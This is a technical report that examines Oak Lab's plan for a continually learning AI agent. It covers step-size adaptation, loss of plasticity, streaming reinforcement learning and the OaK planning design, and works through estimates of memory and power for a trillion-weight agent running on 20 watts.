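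These tests show a real defect in Adam and RMSProp, but they use problems that suit IDBD. Sutton designed the 20-input test for the 1992 paper, and engineers use Adam for deep networks, where gradients do differ greatly in size. IDBD also has a serious weakness, because its best $\theta$ can vary widely between problems and an agent that runs for years can't stop to have it retuned. When Degris and colleagues changed the size of the flipping weights from 0.1 to 10, the best $\theta$ shifted by five orders of magnitude, while the best step size for plain gradient descent didn't change. A 2012 variant called Autostep tries to remove the need for tuning, but Degris and colleagues still called practical step-size optimization in deep networks an open question. *Learning to Forget* (2026) extends IDBD with weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights toward zero, but again in linear regression.

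Oak Lab's method is NetworkIDBD, a version of IDBD for neural networks that Sutton and Javed introduced in the lab's first research post. The Next Web reports that they tested it on data that mix a predictable pattern with noise, and that it learned the pattern but not the noise, while gradient descent learned both. The article gives no network size, task or error rate, so it is weak evidence that the method would work at scale.

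Extending IDBD to networks is difficult because each weight's effect depends on many others. To calculate exactly how every $\beta$ affects every weight, a program would need a number for each pair, or a trillion numbers for a million weights. IDBD keeps only the effect of each $\beta$ on its own weight. This shortcut is reasonable in a linear model but less so in a deep network, where a change in an early layer alters the inputs to all the later ones. Degris and colleagues note that Nicol Schraudolph extended the idea to networks with several layers in 1999. Engineers still adopted Adam, so Oak Lab needs to show what its version does better than Schraudolph's.

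### Replacing units that contribute little

Even with well-chosen step sizes, a network can run out of useful units. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues dealt with this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, which *Nature* published in 2024. Their algorithm, continual backpropagation, adds a small step to ordinary training. After each update, the program revises a score for every unit, called its utility:

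$$u \leftarrow d\,u + (1-d)\,|a|\sum_k |w_k|.$$

Here $a$ is the unit's output, the $w_k$ are the weights on its connections to the next layer, and $d$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes the utility a running average. A unit with a typical output of 0.5 and outgoing weights that add up to 2 has a utility of about 1. A unit with an output of 0.9 and outgoing weights that add up to 0.1 has a utility of 0.09, because its output has little effect on the next layer.

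The program then replaces a tiny fraction of the units, starting with the lowest scores. A replaced unit gets new random incoming weights, as at the start of training, and outgoing weights of zero, so that it doesn't disturb what the network already computes. Its utility is then also zero, so the algorithm protects new units for a set number of steps to keep the program from replacing them again at once. If the fraction is one in ten thousand per step and a layer has 1,000 mature units, the program replaces one unit every ten steps. Sutton described the procedure to Sequoia Capital's interviewers as generate and test, in which the algorithm generates random units and backpropagation tests which ones are useful.

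Dohare and colleagues trained networks on thousands of successive tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. In the 2023 preprint, a network trained in the ordinary way got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear model. Networks trained with continual backpropagation did not show this decline. In another experiment, an 18-layer network with about 11 million weights learned to recognize 100 kinds of picture, starting with five and adding five at a time. By the end, ordinary training had left it less accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, and continual backpropagation removed most of that loss. The researchers also found a loss of plasticity in a simulated four-legged robot when the friction of its floor kept changing.

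This is strong evidence that networks can lose plasticity and that continual backpropagation keeps them able to learn. But the photograph and robot experiments trained on batches, and none of them tested whether a network keeps what it has learned. The photograph test never returned to old pairs of objects, and the network that learned 100 kinds of picture kept training on the old ones along with the new.

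### Reinforcement learning on a stream

In the photograph tests, the program had the right answers. An agent that learns by trial and error has to construct its own, usually with a value function, a prediction of how much reward will follow from the present situation. Each time step provides a slightly better-informed prediction, and the difference is the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

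where $r$ is the reward, $s$ and $s'$ are the old and new situations, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the agent predicted 5, received a reward of 1 and now predicts 6. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 the revised figure is 1 + 5.4 = 6.4, so the error is 1.4 and the earlier prediction should rise. An eligibility trace, a fading sum of recent gradients, lets one error correct several earlier predictions without the agent having to store the experiences. At the settings that Elsayed and colleagues and their successors use, a gradient still has about a tenth of its original influence after ten steps.

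These errors vary widely in size and depend on the agent's own changing predictions, so one bad update can lead to more. Elsayed and colleagues' remedy, Stream-X, has three parts. It rescales inputs and rewards by their running averages and spreads, so that no task has unusually large numbers. Inside the network, it rescales the values entering each layer (layer normalization) and starts with most connections at zero so that dissimilar situations interfere less.

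The last part limits the size of each update. In the original version, an optimizer called ObGD caps the step size at

$$\frac{1}{\kappa\,\max(|\delta|,1)\,\lVert z\rVert_1},$$

where $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the eligibility trace and $\kappa$ is a constant of about 2 or 3. When $\kappa$ is 2, the movements of all the weights together can never add up to more than 0.5 in one step, however large the error. The revised paper uses a different optimizer that divides each weight's proposed change by the largest one it has seen recently. If the usual change is 0.1 and a freak event proposes 50, the weight still moves by no more than one step size. The cost is that ordinary changes have little effect for a while afterwards, until the memory of the 50 has faded.

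Each Stream-X algorithm used the same settings for all tasks. The algorithms learned where the stripped-down ones had failed, and often matched versions that train on batches. When the floor under a simulated robot alternated between levels of friction, Stream-X recovered after each change and did better than PPO and SAC. A physical four-legged robot learned to follow a heading over many hours in a laboratory where conditions varied naturally. Another version learned Pong from the screen image on an ESP32-S3, a cheap microcontroller with very little memory. That is the best evidence so far that a program can learn this way on small hardware, although Pong is one of the easiest Atari games.

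### Setting the effect of an update

ObGD limits how far the weights move, but the same movement can change a prediction a lot in one situation and hardly at all in another. In *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues instead choose how much the prediction should change and calculate the step size from that. Sutton is again a co-author.

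Let $g$ be the gradient of the prediction, which measures how sensitive it is to each weight. A normal update moves the weights by $\alpha\delta g$, and for small movements this changes the prediction by about $\alpha\delta\lVert g\rVert^2$. If the update should remove a fraction $\eta$ of the error, then

$$\alpha\,\delta\,\lVert g\rVert^2 = \eta\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = \frac{\eta}{\lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

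Suppose the error is 2 and $\eta$ is 0.5, so the prediction should move by 1. The step size then has to be 0.125 if $\lVert g\rVert^2$ is 4, and 0.00125 if it is 400. A fixed step size of 0.01 would move the prediction by only 0.08 in the first case and by 8 in the second, overshooting the target by 6. Engineers have used the same idea in linear filters since the 1960s. Sharifnassab and colleagues extended it to eligibility traces and to the part of the agent that chooses actions, where they set the typical change in an action's probability at about 5% per update.

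The researchers ran the method 30 times on each task, for five million steps in the simulated control tasks. It averaged 6,227 on a simulated humanoid robot, against 4,920 for Stream-X, and 5,513 on a four-legged one, against 4,898. The new method also depended less on reward scaling. Without it, Stream-X fell to 558 on the four-legged robot, while the new method scored 5,423. But the new method still needs some of the older safeguards. Without scaled inputs, its score on the humanoid fell from 6,227 to 718. One simulated task, turning an object with a finger, was also unstable until the researchers lowered $\eta$.

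Sharifnassab and colleagues estimate that one SAC update takes about 6,433 operations for each weight in a network, about 140 times as many as the 46 their streaming method takes. When they let SAC run only until it had used the same total computation as their method, it scored 144 on the four-legged robot. This limit severely handicaps SAC, which got only about 36,000 steps of experience against the streaming method's five million. The comparison still makes sense if computation is scarce and experience is plentiful, as they are for Oak Lab. The streaming method uses less computation entirely because it doesn't repeat examples. SAC processes 256 examples in each update, so it uses about 25 operations per weight on each, little more than half of what the streaming method uses.

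The method could still make the agent forget, because the step size guarantees the intended change only for the current situation. If the prediction there barely responds to the weights, the program has to change them a lot, which can badly damage predictions for other situations. A safeguard against this made no difference in the researchers' tests, but those tests didn't check whether the agent had kept skills from earlier tasks. The step size also depends on the action the agent happens to take, so the agent can end up favoring a worse action over a better one. In the humanoid tasks, the resulting updates pointed in nearly the right direction, but for the four-legged robot they matched it much less closely.

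### A test from outside Alberta

Most of this evidence comes from people who developed the methods. Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues at Yale University checked it in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026). They first trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal using batches, the ordinary method. Then they switched it to streaming, and after 500,000 steps they disabled one leg, moved the goals or changed the floor's friction. The robot had 1.5 million steps to adapt, which would take about 42 hours at ten steps a second.

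The robot with the disabled leg reached its goal 6% of the time if its weights stayed fixed. With an adaptive version of ObGD, the success rate peaked at 97% and averaged 75% over the whole period. PPO, which trains on batches, peaked at no more than 49%, and streaming with Adam peaked at 19%. After the goals moved, the best streaming version, which added layer normalization, peaked at 85% and averaged 44%. The averages deserve more weight than the peaks, because each peak is the best of 150 evaluations, some of which will be high by chance. The floor results are hard to interpret, since the researchers set the friction coefficient to −1.8, which no real floor has. PPO is also not the strongest comparison, because it discards its data after each round of updates. An algorithm with a large replay buffer might have adapted faster.

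Continual backpropagation had mixed effects. After the goals moved, it raised average success from 18% to 25%, and the robot recovered sooner than with any other version. But it lowered average success with the disabled leg from 75% to 70%. It also lost the most performance of any version in the initial period, before anything changed, when the robot only had to keep a skill it already had.

The methods did worse when the robots had to handle objects. Every version became unstable with its earlier settings, so Vitchutripop and colleagues had to retune the settings, which an agent in use could not do. A robot arm that had to push a cube to a new position reached a 78% success rate, then fell to about 20% as it kept learning. A humanoid that had to carry a box with some of its joints impaired improved from 8% to 25% at best. Each of its actions consists of more than twice as many numbers as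 the four-legged robot's. Streaming updates can therefore help a pretrained robot recover from an injury, but a robot that keeps learning can also lose a solution it has found.

### Whether forgetting is curable

Sutton bases his claim that forgetting is "totally curable" on combining separate step sizes with a supply of new units. In the 20-input test, IDBD protected the fifteen constant weights from noise, but a delivery robot that returns to a district after a month away needs a different kind of retention.

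Suppose one weight should be 1 in the first district and −1 in the second. With a large step size, the robot adapts quickly but has to relearn the weight after every move. With a tiny step size, the weight stays close to one value and is wrong half the time. Since no step size lets one weight hold both values, the network needs separate units for the two districts, each active in only one, so that learning in the second district doesn't change the first district's unit. Generate and test is meant to create these units.

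Continual backpropagation can work against this. Its utility score is an average over recent steps, and a unit used in the first district is inactive in the second. If $d$ is 0.99, an inactive unit loses 99% of its score in about 460 steps, or 46 seconds at ten steps a second. It then becomes one of the first candidates for replacement, even though the robot will need it again next month. A longer average would protect it but would also keep useless units for longer. Fixing this requires a better way to distinguish useless units from temporarily inactive ones, and none of the experiments above tests one.

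The big world hypothesis also rules out the strongest reading of the claim, because it implies that the agent must give up some old knowledge to make room for new. Degris and colleagues accept this when they describe continual learning as deciding what to keep and what to let go. "Totally curable" could fairly mean that the agent forgets only what it is least likely to need. That is possible in principle, but the published tests don't measure it. Vitchutripop and colleagues explicitly left forgetting out. The robot on alternating floors comes closest. It kept improving over repeated changes, which suggests that it retained something, but recovering after a change doesn't show that it performed well when it first returned to a familiar floor.

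Researchers can slow or prevent the loss of plasticity in networks of moderate size, and they can make streaming updates stable in small networks. They have plausible components of a solution to forgetting, but haven't yet shown that the components work together.

### The distance to a trillion parameters

The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards. The table gives approximate sizes, calculated from the layers that the researchers list.

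| Method | Largest network | Hardest task | Times smaller than a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDBD, in the tests by Degris and colleagues | 20 weights | following five changing weights among 20 | 50 billion |
| NetworkIDBD | no published figure in press accounts | separating a pattern from noise | unknown |
| Continual backpropagation | 11 million weights, trained on batches | learning 100 kinds of picture in stages | 90,000 |
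| Stream-X and intentional updates | at most 1.2 million weights | Atari games and simulated humanoids; for Stream-X, also a physical robot | 800,000 |
| Streaming on pretrained robots, by Vitchutripop and colleagues | a few hundred thousand weights | carrying a box with impaired joints, with little success | several million |

The 1.2-million-weight network plays MinAtar, a set of simplified games. The network for full Atari games has only about 180,000 weights, and the networks for the simulated control tasks have fewer than 100,000 each. Sharifnassab and colleagues could train their networks on a single ordinary processor, so computing requirements alone don't explain why nobody in these studies tried a network a hundred times larger.

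Methods that work on small networks may fail on large ones. ObGD limits the total movement of all the weights, so each weight can move less on average as the network grows. With a trillion weights, a limit of 0.5 leaves an average of half a trillionth for each. A method that updates only a few weights at a time could avoid this, but it would have to choose the right ones. Intentional updates adjust to the network's sensitivity, so they may scale better, though changing one prediction slightly could still disturb many others. Lewandowski and colleagues found that deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain the benefits of continual learning, which is another reason not to assume that size will help.

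The agent also gets little experience relative to its size. At ten steps a second, an agent that never stops gets about 315 million time steps a year, or one for every 3,200 of its trillion weights. A single step can contain a lot of information, such as a whole camera image, but an agent that begins with random weights would still need to learn much more from each step than any of these systems has. A later agent could start with weights copied from an older one. If Javed is right that developers must train a new model from the beginning with these methods, the first Oak agent will have no such weights to copy and will face this problem.

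Sutton and Javed need not wait to measure forgetting, even though Javed expects results to get worse before they get better. They could already do it on one processor by training a network of 100,000 weights on ten tasks in turn, then testing it again on the first task before it could relearn it. A clear success would be better evidence that the proposed cure for forgetting works than another high score on Atari.

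## Adding up the power for acting, learning and planning

An agent that takes ten steps a second on 20 watts has 2 joules for each step. Its design determines what it can do with that energy. Sutton's design is called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of acting together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking to a door and stopping in front of it. The knowledge consists of predictions about what will happen if the agent follows an option.

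### From an open door to a plan

MIT CSAIL, which hosted Sutton's lecture in May 2026, lists the five steps of the design: create a feature, pose the problem of achieving it, learn to solve that problem, learn a model of the solution, and plan with the model. The agent repeats this cycle for as long as it runs.

*The Era of Experience* (2025), a set of notes on Sutton's ideas, uses a door as its example, which also suits the delivery robot. First, the robot's program builds a feature, a number computed from its observations, that is high when the front door of an apartment building is open. Second, it makes achieving that feature a subtask. Third, it practices until it has an option that works, which is to press the handle, push, and stop once the door is open. Fourth, it learns a model of the option, which predicts that about 30 time steps later the robot will face a hallway and have slightly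 less battery. Fifth, it plans, and can compare opening the door and taking the elevator with leaving the parcel at the gate, without predicting every movement of its arm. Being in the hallway can then become a feature, which starts the cycle again one level up.

Sutton's example, according to The Tech, was a baby trying to get a toy to repeat a sound. Javed told Sequoia Capital's interviewers that elite athletes have odd private names, or no names at all, for very specific things they do. The athletes found these abstractions themselves, and the founders want an agent that does the same.

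Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the last four steps in detail. Their agent estimates the value of a situation by multiplying each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adding up the results. To pose a subtask for feature $i$, the program swaps $w_i$ for a bonus weight $\overline{w}_i$, one of the highest values that weight has had. Stopping while the feature is high then earns the agent an extra

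$$(\overline{w}_i - w_i)\,x_i.$$

Suppose an open door is worth 0.2 to the robot today but was worth 1 last week, when it had a parcel for someone inside. The bonus is 0.8, so the robot learns to open the door before it next needs to. If the door's value never changed, the robot could learn that value once and would not need the option for planning.

The agent still collects its ordinary rewards and penalties while it practices. Sutton and colleagues tested the effect of this in a simulated world of two rooms and 72 squares, with a field of penalties between the start and the doorway. With a bonus weight of 1, the agent learned to reach the doorway by going around the field, and with a weight of 100 it learned to walk straight through. Planning with the roundabout option found a good route much faster than planning with single moves alone, while planning with the direct option was slower.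 One possible reason is that the planner has to compute another prediction for every option, so on a power budget a bad option wastes energy each time the planner considers it.

The planner itself repeats one calculation. For a situation $x$, it considers each option $o$, adds the reward $\hat r$ that the model predicts along the way to the value $\hat v$ of the predicted end point $\hat n$, and moves its estimate for $x$ toward the best total:

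$$\hat v(x) \;\leftarrow\; \max_{o}\,\bigl[\hat r(x,o) + \hat v(\hat n(x,o))\bigr].$$

Each bracket is one look-ahead. If opening the door has a reward of −0.1 and leads to a hallway with a value of 0.9, the total is 0.8, which is higher than the 0.5 for leaving the parcel at the gate.

### Which parts exist

In the two-room world, the agent learned its models by wandering at random for 50,000 steps, and after about 20,000 the models were good enough to produce nearly optimal plans. In a harder test, with four rooms and moves that went astray a third of the time, planning was faster with options of this kind than with three other kinds. Planning with single moves started more slowly but ended with a slightly higher estimated value, a difference that Sutton and colleagues say may not be significant.

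These experiments leave out the first step. The researchers supplied the features, one for each square, and chose the doorways as subtasks. They also ran the steps one after another, whereas an OaK agent has to run them all at once. They used the name "Oak" for a future version that would build its own features and judge them by how useful they were in planning.

That version of the agent doesn't exist at scale yet. Sutton said in May 2026 that he couldn't show large examples mainly because reliable continual learning was missing, The Tech reported. The same article lists a second gap, building new features from existing ones. Sutton also said he could imagine the core of such an agent fitting in about five pages of code. A short program can still need a lot of power, because its power use depends on how many numbers it processes in each step.

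In the two-room world, the model of one option is a 72-by-72 table that predicts how every feature will change, plus 72 numbers for the reward. The models of the four moves and one option therefore take about 26,000 numbers. With $d$ features the table has $d^2$ entries, and if every feature has its own option, the models need about $d^3$ numbers, or a trillion at 10,000 features. A robot that has to recognize doors, elevators, dogs and customers could easily need 10,000 features, so a trillion parameters is a plausible size for this design. A network that shares weights between options would need fewer, but nobody has built one for OaK.

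### Keeping a trillion weights

At 8 bits each, a trillion weights take up one terabyte. IDBD, the step-size method from the previous section, keeps two more numbers per weight, bringing the total to three terabytes. The eligibility traces that carry an error back to earlier predictions would add a fourth.

Computers keep the data they are working on in DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to keep reading and rewriting every bit, about every 32 milliseconds in the DDR5 type, according to *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025). This refreshing draws power even when no program is using the data.

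Micron's data sheet *LPDDR5X SDRAM* (2025) lists the currents for a low-power type of DRAM made for phones and other small devices. One chip holds two gigabytes, so a terabyte takes about 500. Multiplying the currents by the supply voltages gives these totals:

| State of the memory | 1 TB | 3 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Asleep at 25°C, typical | 0.8 W | 2.3 W |
| Asleep at 65°C, typical | 2.5 W | 7.4 W |
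| Asleep at 85°C, maximum | 15 W | 44 W |
| Awake and refreshing, maximum | 28 W | 84 W |

Javed's remark that storage alone would probably take more than 20 watts is therefore about right for memory that stays active in the worst conditions, but too pessimistic for memory that sleeps between uses. Apple's *Mac Studio power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information* confirms this for a commercial desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, which draws 9 watts from the wall when idle, including the processor and power supply losses. Two of them hold a terabyte on 18 watts. TweakTown's *Apple Mac Studio cluster* reports that four machines with the same processor idled at about 33 watts together. But two idle machines leave only 2 watts for computation and have no room for IDBD's extra numbers. Under full load, one of Apple's machines draws 270 watts.

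Other kinds of memory don't need refreshing. SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, uses six transistors per bit, so a terabyte would need 48 trillion transistors, the total in more than a hundred of the largest graphics processors. Flash keeps its contents with the power off, but its cells wear out. A cell that survives 3,000 rewrites, which is typical for consumer drives, would last five minutes if the agent changed it ten times a second. Flash also takes more energy to read. A fast drive that reads 7 gigabytes a second on 7 watts uses about 125 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, some 30 times as much as low-power DRAM.

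Newer types of memory, such as magnetic, resistive and phase-change, also keep data without power, and a program can rewrite single values in them. These chips hold much less data than flash or DRAM chips, and writing to them usually takes more energy than reading from them. Some also wear out. A cell that lasts for a million writes would fail after about 28 hours at ten writes a second.

A sensible design would combine memory types. The robot could keep its knowledge of distant districts in flash and load it into DRAM when its route changes. At the drive's rate, loading 100 gigabytes would take 14 seconds and use 100 joules, as much energy as the power budget allows in five seconds. Those weights would still count as useful parameters under the deletion test, since the robot would perform worse in those districts without them.

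### Moving the weights

The agent also has to bring its weights to the processor. When a chip on Micron's data sheet reads at full speed, it draws about 0.55 watts and delivers 137 billion bits a second, or about 4 picojoules a bit. Reading a terabyte once then takes

$$8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits} \times 4 \times 10^{-12}\ \text{J} = 32\ \text{J}.$$

At ten steps a second, just reading every weight once per step would take 320 watts, 16 times the 20-watt target. The 2 joules available for each step would be enough to read about 6% of the weights.

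The data sheet leaves out the energy that the processor uses to receive the data, so the real figure is higher. Micron's *The role of low-power (LP) memory in data center workloads* reports a test of the same type of memory in a server. The memory used 19.9 watts while programs read and wrote 293 gigabytes a second, or 8.5 picojoules a bit. An agent that spent its whole 20 watts on this memory could move about 29 gigabytes in each step, just under 3% of a terabyte. Ordinary DDR5 server memory needed 86.5 watts for 215 gigabytes a second, or about 50 picojoules a bit. Micron sells both types, and its low-power figure comes from a model by the chip's maker rather than a measurement, but the currents in the data sheet suggest that the figure is at least roughly right. The calculations below use 4 picojoules a bit, which favors Oak Lab.

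Learning multiplies the traffic. In each step, the agent reads the weights once to make its predictions and again to work out how much each contributed to the error. For every weight it changes, IDBD then has to read two more numbers and write three back. If the agent uses $A$ weights in a step and changes $U$ of them, and each number takes 8 bits, the memory energy is about

$$E = 32\ \text{pJ} \times (2A + 5U).$$

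When $A$ and $U$ are both a trillion, $E$ is 224 joules per step, or 2,240 watts at ten steps a second. This is close to the 2,000 watts Sutton started from in his Moore's law calculation. The match is probably a coincidence, but his starting point is reasonable even for an agent that updates every weight in every step. Javed added in the same interview that the right algorithm could already use less than 2,000 watts, which is possible under this formula if the algorithm updates only a minority of the weights in each step.

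The agent can't save power by putting off learning. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), by Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, requires an agent that learns or plans to do so on every time step, with no special training periods.

However, an agent can use less power by taking steps less often. At 224 joules per step, an agent that updates a trillion weights would average 20 watts if it took one step every 11 seconds. The agent that adjusts a building's heating once a minute would need less than 4 watts for memory traffic and, with three terabytes of DRAM in sleep mode between steps, another 2 to 7 watts for storage. A purpose-built machine may therefore already be able to meet the power target if its job is slow enough, though the agent might not control the heating any better than a thermostat.

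### Arithmetic and the missing batch

Making a prediction takes two floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and computing the corrections takes about four more. For a trillion weights, that is 6 trillion FLOP per step. Running ten steps a second on 20 watts would require 3 trillion FLOP per joule.

Nvidia's B200 chip is rated as efficient enough to do the agent's arithmetic within 20 watts. The earlier H100, from 2022, is rated at about 2,000 trillion 8-bit FLOP a second on 700 watts, or 2.8 trillion per joule. The B200 is rated at about 4,500 trillion a second on 1,000 watts, or 4.5 trillion per joule. At that efficiency, the agent's arithmetic would take about 13 watts.

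Real learning methods need more than the minimum number of operations per weight. The streaming method that Sharifnassab and colleagues tested takes about 46, which would raise the total to about 100 watts. That is far over the 20-watt budget but only about a twentieth of the 2,240 watts for memory traffic.

Chips also reach their rated speeds only with large batches. The B200 can perform about 560 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory. With a batch of several hundred examples, the chip uses each weight in that many operations before it needs the next one. An agent with a single stream uses each weight in only two operations, so the chip would run at less than half a percent of its rated speed while making a prediction.

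The same comparison works for energy. At 4 picojoules a bit, fetching an 8-bit weight takes 32 picojoules. Using it for one example takes two operations, about 0.44 picojoules at the B200's rating. If $B$ examples share the fetch, the energy per weight and example is

$$\frac{32}{B} + 0.44\ \text{pJ}.$$

| Examples sharing each fetch | Energy per example for a trillion weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32.4 J |
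| 16 | 2.4 J |
| 72 | 0.9 J |
| 256 | 0.6 J |

In a batch of 256, each prediction takes about a 57th of the energy it takes alone. The agent can't get this saving by waiting for more observations. At ten steps a second, collecting 16 would take 1.6 seconds, and the agent has to act on each one before the next arrives. A data center couldn't batch requests from many such agents either, because each agent would have learned different weights from its own experience.

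By these figures, learning from each experience only once reduces energy use much less than it reduces computation. Oak Lab expects savings of orders of magnitude, according to The Next Web. That is plausible for computation, because a program with replay may go through 256 stored examples in every time step. But the program fetches each weight only once for all 256, so by the formula above its predictions take about 146 joules, against 32.4 for the streaming agent's single example. The streaming agent therefore does 1/256 of the arithmetic but uses about 22% of the energy. The energy saving would be larger in a network small enough to stay inside the processor, like those in the streaming experiments so far, because it needs very little traffic to outside memory.

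### Using a few weights at a time

Many large language models already avoid reading all their weights. They consist of hundreds of small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Willison (2026) describes how hobbyists run such models on home computers by leaving the experts in flash and loading only those needed for the next token. One hobbyist ran Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time, on a laptop with 96 gigabytes of memory. Another ran a 397-billion-parameter model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second. Neither model learned while it ran, and an agent that takes ten steps a second would have to work about 17 times as fast as the iPhone.

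Still, Kimi K2.5 shows that a network can be useful while it reads only about 3% of a trillion weights at a time. The formula for memory traffic gives these totals at ten steps a second:

| Weights used per step | Weights changed per step | Power for memory traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 2,240 W |
| 32 billion | 32 billion | 72 W |
| 10 billion | 10 billion | 22 W |
| 10 billion | 1 billion | 8 W |

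Reading 32 billion fixed weights once per step would take only 10 watts. Learning takes the total over the 20-watt limit, and the agent has to use only about 1% of its weights and change only about 0.1% to get comfortably below it again.

IDBD suits this approach because its rules leave an input's weight, step size and trace unchanged when the input is zero, so the program can skip all three. Eligibility traces are harder to accommodate because they cover about the last ten steps, so the program has to return to weights it used a second ago. If each step used a different 1% of the network, ten steps would involve 10%, and updating those 100 billion weights in every step would take at least 160 watts. The traces fit within the power budget only if the agent uses mostly the same weights from one step to the next, as a robot on one street might.

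Using few weights at a time makes the agent less capable. Something has to choose the right 1% before the agent reads it, and when the choice is wrong, the agent acts as if it had never learned what it needs. Each part of the network also gets less practice, since a part that is active 1% of the time learns from only about 3 million of the agent's 315 million time steps a year. And if the robot learns in one district that dogs cause delays, it may have to learn this again in another, where it uses different weights. But keeping the weights separate also protects old knowledge. The same kind of network therefore saves power and reduces forgetting, which is the best argument for pursuing Oak Lab's two aims together.

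Lower precision would also save energy. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 8 would halve both the storage and the traffic. That works fairly well for models with fixed weights, but learning needs finer steps than prediction. An 8-bit weight between −1 and 1 can change only in increments of about 0.008. If a small step size makes an update only 0.0001, the computer rounds the result back to the old value, so the weight never changes, even if the same update is repeated many times. Most of an OaK agent's step sizes would be tiny, so it would run into this problem constantly.

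A common solution is to round at random. The computer moves the weight by a full jump about once in 78 updates, which is correct on average and avoids the other 77 writes. But each jump is 78 times larger than the intended update, which adds noise to the weights that the small step sizes should protect. Sixteen-bit numbers would avoid most of the noise but double the storage and traffic.

The agent could also update less often. If it learned from only one step in ten, it would save nine-tenths of the energy used to change weights, but it would learn nothing from most of its experience and would break the Alberta Plan's rule. If it added up the corrections from ten steps and applied them together, it would lose less, but it would be training on small batches again. Learning only from large errors is more promising, since the agent already predicts most steps on a familiar street well. The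 risk is that many of the errors IDBD uses to recognize a useful input are small.

### What planning adds

If the agent uses 10 billion weights per step and changes a billion of them, memory traffic takes 8 watts. The power supply wastes about 2 of the 20 watts, and three terabytes of DRAM in sleep mode take about 5. That leaves about 5 watts for the processor and for planning.

If the agent's planning model also uses 10 billion weights at a time, each look-ahead takes 0.32 joules. Even with all 5 remaining watts, the agent could run only about 15 look-aheads a second, or one or two per step. DeepMind's MuZero ran 50 simulations per move in Atari games and 800 in Go. For this agent, 50 look-aheads per step would take 160 watts.

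OaK addresses this problem with options. Opening the door takes the robot 30 steps. A model of single steps would have to predict them one after another, using 9.6 joules, while a model of the whole option needs one prediction and 0.32 joules. The saving would be far larger for a trip across the city. So the abstractions that Sutton and Javed want for intelligence would also bring planning within the power budget. The founders haven't measured this saving, and Sutton and colleagues counted look-aheads rather than joules in their experiments.

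The agent still has to decide which options to consider. In the version with 10,000 features and a separate model for each option, one model has 100 million weights, and a look-ahead takes about 3 millijoules. Five watts would power about 1,500 look-aheads a second. But comparing all 10,000 options from a single situation would mean reading all trillion weights, which would take 32 joules. A planner that looked at 20 well-chosen options in each situation could consider about 75 situations a second, which might be plenty for a delivery robot. Researchers use the term "search control" for choosing which situations to plan from. Sutton and colleagues describe it as an open problem and write that methods for deciding which models to use in planning have yet to be invented.

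Planning can be more energy-efficient than acting because the agent receives real observations one at a time but can imagine many situations at once and run them through the model as a batch. If 16 imagined situations share each fetch of 10 billion weights, the 16 look-aheads take about 0.4 joules in total instead of 5. Within its power budget, the agent could then run about 200 look-aheads a second. But the situations can share weights only if they use the same 1% of the network, and plans worth comparing often lead to different places. A robot choosing between two streets can probably use one part of its network for both, but a robot choosing between the street and the elevator may have to read two parts and use energy for each.

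## Choosing hardware and testing the ten-year forecast

Sutton argued for the 20-watt target with a short calculation in the Sequoia Capital interview. If the energy efficiency of computers doubles every 18 months, it grows by a factor of $2^{t/1.5}$ in $t$ years. Over ten years it grows about 100-fold, so an agent that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 watts in 2036.

If efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves by a factor of about 100 in ten years but only about 10 in five. Sutton applied the factor of 100 to "five to ten years". At his rate, Oak Lab would have to start from 200 watts today to reach 20 watts by 2031. The forecast also depends on two assumptions, that an agent could already run on 2,000 watts and that efficiency still doubles every 18 months.

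### Whether 2,000 watts is enough today

Javed thinks the right algorithm could run on less than 2,000 watts even now, but he didn't point to a machine that does this. The streaming experiments described earlier are far too small to demonstrate it, since their largest network has about 1.2 million weights.

Hardware already on sale gets fairly close on paper. Apple's Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory draws at most 270 watts. Six of them draw up to about 1,600 watts and have three terabytes of memory, enough for a trillion 8-bit weights and the two extra numbers that IDBD keeps for each. Each machine can move about 819 gigabytes a second to and from memory, so all six can move 4.9 terabytes. Updating every weight moves seven terabytes per time step, so a step would take at least 1.4 seconds, 14 times the limit for an agent that takes ten steps a second. The six machines could keep up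 if each step used and changed no more than 70 billion weights.

Sutton's 2,000 watts is therefore a reasonable figure for the hardware. Oak Lab still lacks a learning method that works at this size.

### How fast AI chips improve

Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip. The corresponding rule for energy is Koomey's law, named after Jonathan Koomey, who found that computations per joule doubled about every 18 months from 1946 to 2000. Sutton uses this rate, but the doubling time since 2000 has been about 2.7 years, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023).

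AI chips have improved faster than that. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. At 40% a year, a hundredfold improvement takes nearly 14 years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean an improvement of only 29% a year and 18 years for a hundredfold improvement.

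Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate*, divided the rated power of data-center chips by their rated speed. They found that the energy per operation falls by 31% a year at 16-bit precision, so a 100-fold reduction takes about 12 years. At the lowest precision each chip supports, the energy falls by 42% a year, and Sutton's factor of 100 would take eight and a half years.

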